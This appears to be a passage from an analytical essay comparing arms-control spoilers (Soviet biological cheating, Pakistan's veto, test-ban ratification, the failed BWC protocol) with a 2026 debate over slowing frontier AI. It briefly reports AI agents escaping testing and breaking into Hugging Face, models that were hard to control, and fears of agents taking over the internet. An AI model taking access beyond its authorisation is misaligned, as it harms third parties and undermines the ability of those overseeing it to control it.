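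Another dispute is over who would be the aggressor. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on the proposal published by the research organisation RAND, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The AI Frontiers article replies that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. This reply is more persuasive when everyone can see that such a bid is under way. If a state calls its project civilian research and its rival calls it a bid for dominance, each can believe that the other broke the peace first.

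Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference, states could enforce MAIM only by threatening physical attacks. Physical attacks would be harder to mistake for accidents, but an unfounded suspicion could start a war.

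## Quiet ways to undermine an agreement: the arms control record

Governments that wanted to stop an arms control agreement have rarely needed leaks or attacks. They could veto the talks, object to the inspections, leave the agreement unratified, or sign it and cheat, and sometimes their own legislatures voted it down. A government with honest objections would also do these things, apart from cheating, and several of the governments described here had serious objections.

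### Joining and cheating

A party can secretly break an agreement only while the others can't check its compliance, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave them no reliable way to check. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final wording.

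At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including those of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

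The West learned most about the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who left it. The director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, and US and British officials then pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Soviet documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it while he was denying it, although his military officials habitually lied to him too. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and agreed to open the military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

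The Soviet government never gave a reason for cheating, because it denied that it was cheating. The records of the original decision remain classified, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Zilinskas thinks part of the explanation is that Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West and promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get support for it.

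Fear may have played a part as well. After President Nixon ended the US offensive programme in November 1969, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told the Soviets, until mid-1971, that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that this deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. But Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a book he wrote with Zilinskas suggests the deception may have led to a huge expansion of work on anthrax. Both could be true if the false reports influenced which weapons the Soviets made but not whether they made any.

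The Soviet Union acted as an inside spoiler, even if fear was one of its reasons. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again claimed that the programme was purely defensive. Zilinskas reported in 2016 that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders, and the convention has no inspection system that could determine what work they do.

A state could similarly hide training runs in a data centre registered to a civilian company, but the Soviet case suggests that employees might expose them before inspectors did.

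### Using a consensus rule

When a negotiating body acts only by consensus, any member can block it. The veto is most powerful at the beginning, because a member that prevents talks from starting never has to argue about a draft.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus and has to agree on a programme of work before it negotiates anything. For decades, many of its members have wanted a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. A 2009 programme of work centred on talks for this treaty, but they never began. In a 2022 decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations.

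Pakistan has been the most visible opponent. Its main objection, according to Pacific Forum, is that the proposed treaty would stop future production but leave existing stocks alone. That matters to a country that is behind. Suppose one state has enough material for 300 warheads and adds enough for 10 a year, while its rival has enough for 100 and adds enough for 20. The rival would catch up in 20 years, but a ban on new production would leave it 200 warheads behind for good. Pakistan has called such a ban a "non-starter" because it would perpetuate asymmetries. It also accuses other states of double standards for cooperating on nuclear technology with a South Asian country, evidently India, that has built up stocks outside international safeguards.

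This reason closely matches Pakistan's security interest, and Pakistan has held to it in public for years. A treaty that covered existing stocks would meet the objection, so offering one would test whether Pakistan means it. The states with the largest stocks have not done so, and nobody knows whether Pakistan would accept. A sceptic could argue that Pakistan chose a condition it knew the others would refuse, and its record so far fits that explanation equally well.

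Pakistan also denies that it is the only obstacle. Dawn reported in 2012 that Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the United Nations that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament or other agenda items either. A government that privately shares Pakistan's reluctance can stay silent and let Pakistan take the blame, so outsiders can't tell from a single veto how many other governments might object. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute, a US representative told the Conference in 2026 that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. This is weak evidence that China wants the talks to fail, but it suggests that Pakistan's agreement might not be enough.

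The dispute has changed little. Explaining a 2025 vote at the United Nations, Pakistan said it had opposed a paragraph urging the Conference to keep the 2009 programme in mind but had supported the resolution as a whole. In August 2026 Pakistan took over the Conference's rotating presidency. According to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), its representative said that when the passengers on a bus cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault. Outside the Conference, a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement in May 2026, as the previous two had, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026).

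Pakistan resembles a holdout more than a spoiler, because it openly refuses terms it considers unfair. Unlike an ordinary holdout, it can block negotiations for everyone else in the Conference, which operates by consensus. An AI developer with the same kind of veto could block talks on freezing the size of training runs, and if it were behind its competitors, it could fairly object that a freeze would preserve their lead.

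### Withholding a required ratification

A treaty's entry-into-force rule can give a veto to states that have already accepted the text. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

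The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is still not in force, thirty years after it opened for signature. According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can take effect. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the other nine: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

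A rule that all 44 states must ratify is fragile even if no one wants to obstruct the treaty. If each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10%. At 99% each, it is about 64%. In reality the decisions aren't independent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some governments have linked their ratification to that of the United States. One refusal can therefore lead to several, and each waiting government can say it is ready to ratify once the others do.

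Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the failure of the United States to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia had a serious argument for equal treatment, since it had accepted an obligation that its main nuclear rival had not. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, before Russia ratified it, so the American position can't by itself explain why Russia acted in 2023. The collapse of relations over the war in Ukraine probably explains the timing better. The revocation made little immediate difference to the treaty's prospects, because eight other required ratifications were already missing. Russia may have meant it mainly as a signal to Washington.

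The treaty's supporters are still trying to bring it into force. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to carry out the treaty, describes this as a central priority of its work in 2025 (CTBTO, 2026).

An AI treaty might similarly take effect only after every state that hosts a leading developer ratifies it. Any of those states could sign the treaty, praise it in speeches and still block it by never ratifying.

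### Rejecting verification as too weak or too intrusive

Almost any inspection system will miss some violations and expose some secrets, so an opponent can usually find a reason to reject it. This is difficult for everyone else because the reason may be correct.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the compliance checks the original treaty lacked. Each state would declare certain facilities, inspectors would visit a sample of them, and members could request investigations of suspicious sites. By 2001 the draft was more than 300 pages long and full of disputed passages, so the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. On 25 July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it, even with changes.

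In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001), Mahley argued that the protocol would be too weak to catch cheats and would still put military and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections can be true. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Suppose a country has 10,000, declares 500 of them, and inspectors visit 50 of those a year. A declared laboratory then has a one-in-ten chance of a visit each year, while a weapons laboratory hidden among the other 9,500 has none unless another state asks for a special investigation. Meanwhile, 50 mostly innocent laboratories a year have to show outsiders how they work.

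He also worried that rival countries or commercial competitors could use the system to make unfounded allegations, and that a company might have to reveal secrets to clear its name after the damage was done. An AI developer could raise the same objection to any inspections its competitors could trigger.

The best evidence that the American objections were sincere is that they were long-standing. Kenneth Ward, a former deputy head of the US delegation, recounts in *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) that the United States blocked negotiations on a similar agreement in 1991 because it thought international inspectors could not verify compliance. Small amounts of a biological agent can be deadly, and the equipment to make them might fit in one room and have ordinary civilian uses. The Clinton administration shared these doubts but decided more openness would be useful anyway.

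The United States may also have had less public motives. Borrie writes in *The Limits of Modest Progress* that it helped weaken the inspection measures it then rejected as too weak, and that it wanted to keep its biodefence research from outside view. Drug and biotechnology companies had lobbied for limits on inspections, partly because a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had gone badly. In USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that industry lobbying had decided the matter and said that government agencies had weighed the protocol's benefits against its costs. Those costs could still have included the companies' concerns.

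Like the United States, Russia resisted strong checks. It wanted the protocol to define the convention's key terms and to set quantities of dangerous organisms below which inspectors would presume a facility innocent. At one session a Canadian delegate asked, with some irony, whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Ward believed Russia's proposals were meant to protect continuing weapons work.

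Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, and it opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Defectors had exposed the Soviet programme, and an anthrax outbreak had occurred in 1979 near a secret Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. Russia's proposals would therefore have excluded two of the most useful kinds of evidence about its own past violations. They are stronger evidence of motive than a general complaint about intrusive inspections, although Ward was Russia's opponent in the talks and no Russian document confirms his reading.

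Ward argues that the negotiations would have failed even without the American rejection. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological technology, and in May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old draft. But in the two days before Mahley spoke, delegations representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. Their support might not have lasted through the final bargaining, but Ward seems too confident that failure was inevitable.

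Borrie takes a middle position. He points out that the other countries could in principle have continued without the United States, but many saw little value in a system that left out its large biotechnology industry. Some of the governments that blamed Washington most loudly had themselves opposed strong checks.

On the last day of a conference in December 2001, the American official John Bolton demanded that members formally end the negotiators' mandate, in return for annual meetings on other measures. This is harder to defend as a technical objection, because the United States could have declined to join a protocol it thought useless without trying to stop other governments from working on one. The demand suggests a wish to prevent any such protocol, though Bolton may simply have believed that more talks would waste everyone's time.

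Members agreed in 2002 to hold meetings on subjects such as disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists, but not on reviving the protocol. More than two decades later, the protocol still has no replacement, and Dando and Whitby (2025) date the failure of the negotiations to Mahley's rejection.

An AI developer could help weaken a proposed audit and then refuse it as too superficial to justify the risk to the developer's secrets. The drafts and proposed amendments would show whether the developer had helped weaken it.

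### Blocking at home

A government can negotiate a treaty in good faith and still fail to get it through its own legislature. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. On 13 October 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It received 48 votes in favor and 51 against, 19 short of the 67 needed if every senator votes. Bower (2008) writes that people considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency.

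Opponents argued that other countries could hide small nuclear tests and that the United States might need to test again to be sure its own weapons worked. These were serious technical questions, but the vote also followed party lines. Every Democrat who voted on the treaty supported it, compared with 7% of Republicans, according to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018). Three years earlier, also under Clinton, 91% of voting Republicans had supported START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that a Republican president had signed. The comparison suggests that party mattered, though a senator could reasonably have supported cuts in weapons and still opposed a permanent ban on testing them.

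Kreps and colleagues built a model of how hawkish senators can turn such doubts into concessions. Each politician has a preferred level of military spending, which is the level that maximises

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and r is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by g, the weight the politician gives to that competition. Hawks have a higher g than doves. The politician's preferred m is √(g × r) − r.

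Suppose the United States spends 15% of its resources on the military and its rival spends 10%. A president with a g of 0.4 would like to cut American spending to 10% even if the rival cut nothing. A senator with a g of 0.625 is content with 15%, but if the rival cut its spending to 5%, the senator would want to cut American spending to about 13%.

This gives a dovish president a credibility problem. The senator wants a treaty only if the rival will keep to it, but this president would sign one either way, so the senator learns little from the signature about whether the treaty is safe. A more hawkish president would agree to cuts only if the rival seemed trustworthy, so the senator can take that president's signature as reassurance.

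Most senators know less than the president about the rival and the weapons, so they look for guidance to colleagues who specialise in defence. Those specialists tend to be hawks, and they can demand concessions in return for their endorsement, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn from an endorsement won this way, because the specialist would have demanded more to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break.

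The study compared two pairs of treaties to see whether presidents had made concessions to win approval. In 1972 Richard Nixon easily won approval for SALT I, which limited long-range nuclear missiles, after promising the military new weapons programmes that his administration was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter had more trouble with SALT II in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, demanded that defence spending rise by at least 4% to 5% after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter eventually offered about 4% and seemed close to winning approval, but he withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

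George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed the Senate with no votes against it. Barack Obama's New START, which was similar in many ways, passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after he had promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. He offered much of that money to win over Senator Jon Kyl, who came out against the treaty anyway. Obama did not withdraw the promise, and he won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker.

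Two pairs of treaties are limited evidence. Relations with Moscow were also worse when Carter and Obama needed votes, which would have made senators more demanding under any president. But the cases show that hawks can use a treaty to get military spending that a president would not otherwise have approved. They may do this in good faith. Nunn believed American defences were too weak, and Carter later said Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion".

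The model also shows why observers cannot identify a senator's motives from a voting record. Some senators may want to deny the other party's president a success. In the model, each of them would make exactly the same demands and cast the same votes as a more hawkish senator without that partisan motive.

The United States has not ratified the test ban. Obama promised in 2009 to seek the Senate's approval "immediately and aggressively", but he never did, according to the Arms Control Association. New START expired in February 2026. CISS reports that an American representative at the Conference on Disarmament criticised the treaty that year for leaving out major Russian weapons and complained that China was not bound by any such agreement.

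Governments have few legitimate ways to deal with domestic opponents of this kind. INSS notes that democratic leaders can't simply suppress the case against an agreement they have negotiated. Supporters of an AI treaty might have to win votes by agreeing to spend more on military AI, which could offset part of the treaty's benefit if it did not cover military systems.

### Which methods leave evidence

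Cheating is the hardest method to detect, though once exposed it is the easiest to condemn. The Soviet programme violated the convention for more than 14 years before the 1989 defection, but it left laboratories, documents and thousands of employees who knew something about it. Once this evidence came to light, honest disagreement was no longer a plausible explanation, because a government that thinks a treaty is unfair has no need to join it and build a secret weapons programme.

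With the other methods, everyone can see at once who is obstructing the agreement, but not why. The timing of a decision can help reveal the motive, as can any attempt to stop others from going ahead. Negotiating records are probably the most useful evidence, because a government has to propose specific wording, and that wording may protect something it would not defend openly.

Other parties can also test whether an objection is sincere by offering to meet it. Suppose Alder refuses an audit because the auditors might copy its model, and Birch suggests that the auditors work only on Alder's premises and computers. If Alder agrees, its objection was probably sincere. If it keeps raising new objections, Birch has more reason to suspect that Alder doesn't want an audit, although a careful company might have several concerns.

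Delaying ratification of a treaty leaves the least evidence to examine, because a government can do so for decades without proposing an amendment, holding a vote or giving a reason.

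## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI development

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of others refused. No government had drafted a treaty, so the argument took place mostly in open letters, essays and interviews. Most of the people involved had a financial or political stake in the outcome, but they gave reasons that deserve an answer.

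### Two letters in July

On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face among the signatories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Four days before the letter, the US government had reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese models.

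Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

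Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

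The next day, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Notebookcheck reports that the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised the statement, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed it as companies.

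The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the chief executives who had signed "could just stop," The Next Web reported. The usual answer, which Fudan University has summarised, is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors without making the world much safer. OpenAI did pause parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. So a company can slow down alone for a few weeks after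 a scare, but it would lose far more by doing so for a year while competitors release better models.

### Amodei's proposal

In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported his remark just after OpenAI released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra.

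On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

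Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how more capable ones might go wrong. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
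- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with him, according to Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing.

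Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, compared this to the airline industry and said that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from competition law. This work is a form of safety coordination, but it doesn't by itself slow AI development.

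There may not yet have been anything for a spoiler to undermine, since no two important parties had clearly committed to negotiating common terms. The July statement was not such a commitment because it was a request from employees to a government. The September endorsements come closer, but endorsing a slowdown is not quite the same as agreeing to negotiate one.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea at once. On 13 September he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said he did not want to lose America's edge over China. The next day he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026).

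Congress was divided. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer had backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). But in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. OpenAI said it supported several bills. Another proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt companies from competition law when they share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That would help companies share information about incidents, but an agreement to limit the pace of development would probably need a much broader exemption.

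China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A Chinese official would have some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted an agreement among democratic countries as well as a global one, and wanted to stop selling China advanced chips. Beijing could see this as an attempt to keep China behind, much as Pakistan sees a ban on producing fissile material. But Amodei suggested in July that China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because it would be in China's own interest.

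### The autumn

The leading companies kept releasing stronger models. Meta announced Muse Wonder, from its most capable model family, on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Releases are an imperfect measure of the pace of development, since a company can release models it trained months earlier. But METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

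The clearest common commitment of the autumn was much weaker than Amodei's plan. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A missing signature does not necessarily show opposition to a slowdown, since Google's leaders had supported one two months earlier.

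Later that month, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had much more powerful models in-house that had been hard to control in tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Each company would be deciding individually, roughly as opponents of a joint slowdown had recommended.

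### The case for letting each company set its own pace

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on 15 September that companies already have a strong incentive to align their models, because people won't want AI agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported his point that companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. In the full post, Zuckerberg (2026) added that trust and alignment were becoming the capabilities that distinguish products, so any laboratory that neglected them would fall behind.

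He cited Meta's own conduct as evidence. The company had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. It used outside evaluators in several areas and had committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. He argued that other companies could do the same without waiting for an agreement.

Zuckerberg also made a political argument that doesn't depend on markets. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power the foundation of safety and warned against trusting a very powerful few to provide for everyone else. Whoever decides how fast AI may advance would hold a lot of power, which should also worry people who fear AI.

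The market argument is most convincing when the fault harms customers. A hospital that receives wrong doses can sue or switch to a competitor. But the victims of OpenAI's escaped agents were other companies, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing. Customers also can't reject a model they never see. Amodei worried most about systems that help build their successors, and these do much of their work inside the laboratory. Liability can cover some harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company can pay.

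Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at a conference the same day that safety should remain a top priority but that companies could handle it themselves. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He is partly right, because defenders also need capable AI, as Hugging Face did after the break-in.

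Huang's rule depends on the company noticing the problem. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A company moving as fast as it can may also be less likely to notice a problem. Amodei, speaking at the same event, argued that slowing down would sacrifice less than people assume, because companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the potential value of existing AI.

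### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*. He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it can meet more easily than start-ups or open-weight developers can. He calls a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and says it would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

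This would be an example of raising rivals' costs, the strategy Salop and Scheffman described. Anthropic was well placed to benefit. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose Alder's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and Cedar's scores 70. If the agreement allows each company to improve by 10 points a year, Cedar will still be 30 points behind after three years. If it instead caps every model's score at 110 until safety research catches up, Cedar can close the gap. Amodei proposed "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which sounds more like the first version.

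Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for a company like Meta, which is behind the leaders yet too large for an exemption, and for open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model if it later turns out that a test missed something.

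Some facts count against the charge. Anthropic would give up some of its speed, and AI-related shares fell after the September calls, while Anthropic was preparing to list its own. OpenAI and xAI supported the proposal even though both were behind Anthropic, but they gave up little by doing so and could gain if Anthropic slowed down first. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, notes that Altman and Amodei were worrying about runaway AI in the 2010s, well before most of their present commercial interests existed. They could still have come to favour the remedies that suit their companies.

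A rule that favours large companies can still be worth having, as Kahn argues with the example of restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison makes AI regulation look a little better than it should, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and losing one would matter more.

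Karpf's own objection is almost the opposite of Sacks's. He wants regulation and doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, so he could object to Amodei's role even if Amodei were sincere.

### What each party could gain or lose

The other parties had interests too. The table shows what each might expect from a joint slowdown.

| Party | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
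| Anthropic | Keeps its lead and has more time for safety research | Some of the growth its investors expect |
| OpenAI | Time to improve its controls after the break-in | A chance to overtake Anthropic |
| Google | Lower risk of an accident that damages its other businesses | A chance to use its large computing resources to pull ahead |
| xAI and Meta | Time to catch up, if the limit applies only to the most advanced models | A chance to catch up, if the limit applies to everyone's rate of progress |
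| Nvidia | Steadier demand, if a slowdown prevents a disaster | Sales of chips for training |
| US government | Lower risk of a catastrophe at home | Its lead over China, if China continues |
| China | Time to catch up, if only US companies slow down | Remaining behind, if everyone slows equally |

xAI and Meta had similar interests but took opposite positions, so commercial interest can't fully explain either. Meta would gain most if its competitors slowed down and it did not. It would have that incentive whether or not Zuckerberg believed what he wrote.

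### Telling an objector from a spoiler

An objector who wants a better agreement can usually say what it would contain. Amodei has described what he wants in some detail, though he has not put numbers on his proposed limits on the rate of progress. The signatories of the open-weights letter wanted legal and commercial measures against the misuse of distillation instead of sweeping restrictions, and Amodei agreed with them on that point. Zuckerberg listed steps each company should take on its own but proposed no terms for a joint agreement. Huang thought a joint slowdown was unnecessary on any terms, and Trump accepted some regulation without describing it.

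A harder test is to address the objection and see whether it persists. The other companies could offer Meta an agreement requiring only what Zuckerberg says Meta already does, which is to use outside evaluators and devote most of its computing power to serving users. The agreement would also need some way to check compliance. If Meta signed, its objection was probably to the slowdown itself. If it refused, it would seem to object to being bound or inspected, which is still very different from sabotage. Sacks's and Trump's objections rely heavily on China, so the equivalent test for them would be a limit that China had accepted and the United States could verify.

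It also matters whether a party keeps its own safety commitments. The main evidence that Meta delayed Muse for safety is Zuckerberg's account. Anthropic promised to give outsiders access, and METR's November assessment did draw on internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

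The last test, whether a party says the same thing in private, is the hardest to judge from the public record. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. If accurate, this would support the capture charge, but the account is second-hand, and Anthropic called it complete nonsense. Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it.

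The evidence about OpenAI is better but hard to interpret. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI had signed the letter defending them. Someone could hold both views, since the letter itself admits that open weights carry real risks, but each position also suited its audience. Altman seems to have been more consistent about pacing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that he told reporters he had discussed the need for it with White House officials. Axios also reported that his main topic in those meetings was the capabilities of OpenAI's next models.

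Covert conduct would be stronger evidence of spoiling than any of this. A company that ran fake accounts against the proposal, or secretly paid an advocacy group to oppose it, would have trouble claiming that its objections were honest. Such accusations are easy to invent, so they should count only if an official body, an AI laboratory or a major news organisation has traced the conduct to its source. Zuckerberg and Huang argued openly under their own names, and on that evidence they are opponents of a slowdown rather than spoilers.

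### Meta's leader and its staff

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, as did Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Zhao wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of AI progress. The Next Web reports that on the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg described the rival laboratories' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

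The signatories commented in a personal capacity, so the chief scientist's signature didn't mean that Meta was a supporter. It would also have been wrong to assume after September that Meta's researchers opposed a slowdown. Zhao and Zuckerberg may not disagree much, because one can want governments to have the tools for a slowdown and still think that companies shouldn't coordinate one now.

In Stedman's terms, the locus of Meta's refusal seems to be its leader. Persuading Zhao would not commit the company to anything, although senior researchers are hard to replace and could put pressure on the leader by threatening to leave. At a company where the leader favoured a slowdown but the staff or investors did not, negotiators would need to persuade the staff or investors instead.

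### Would one refusal defeat a slowdown?

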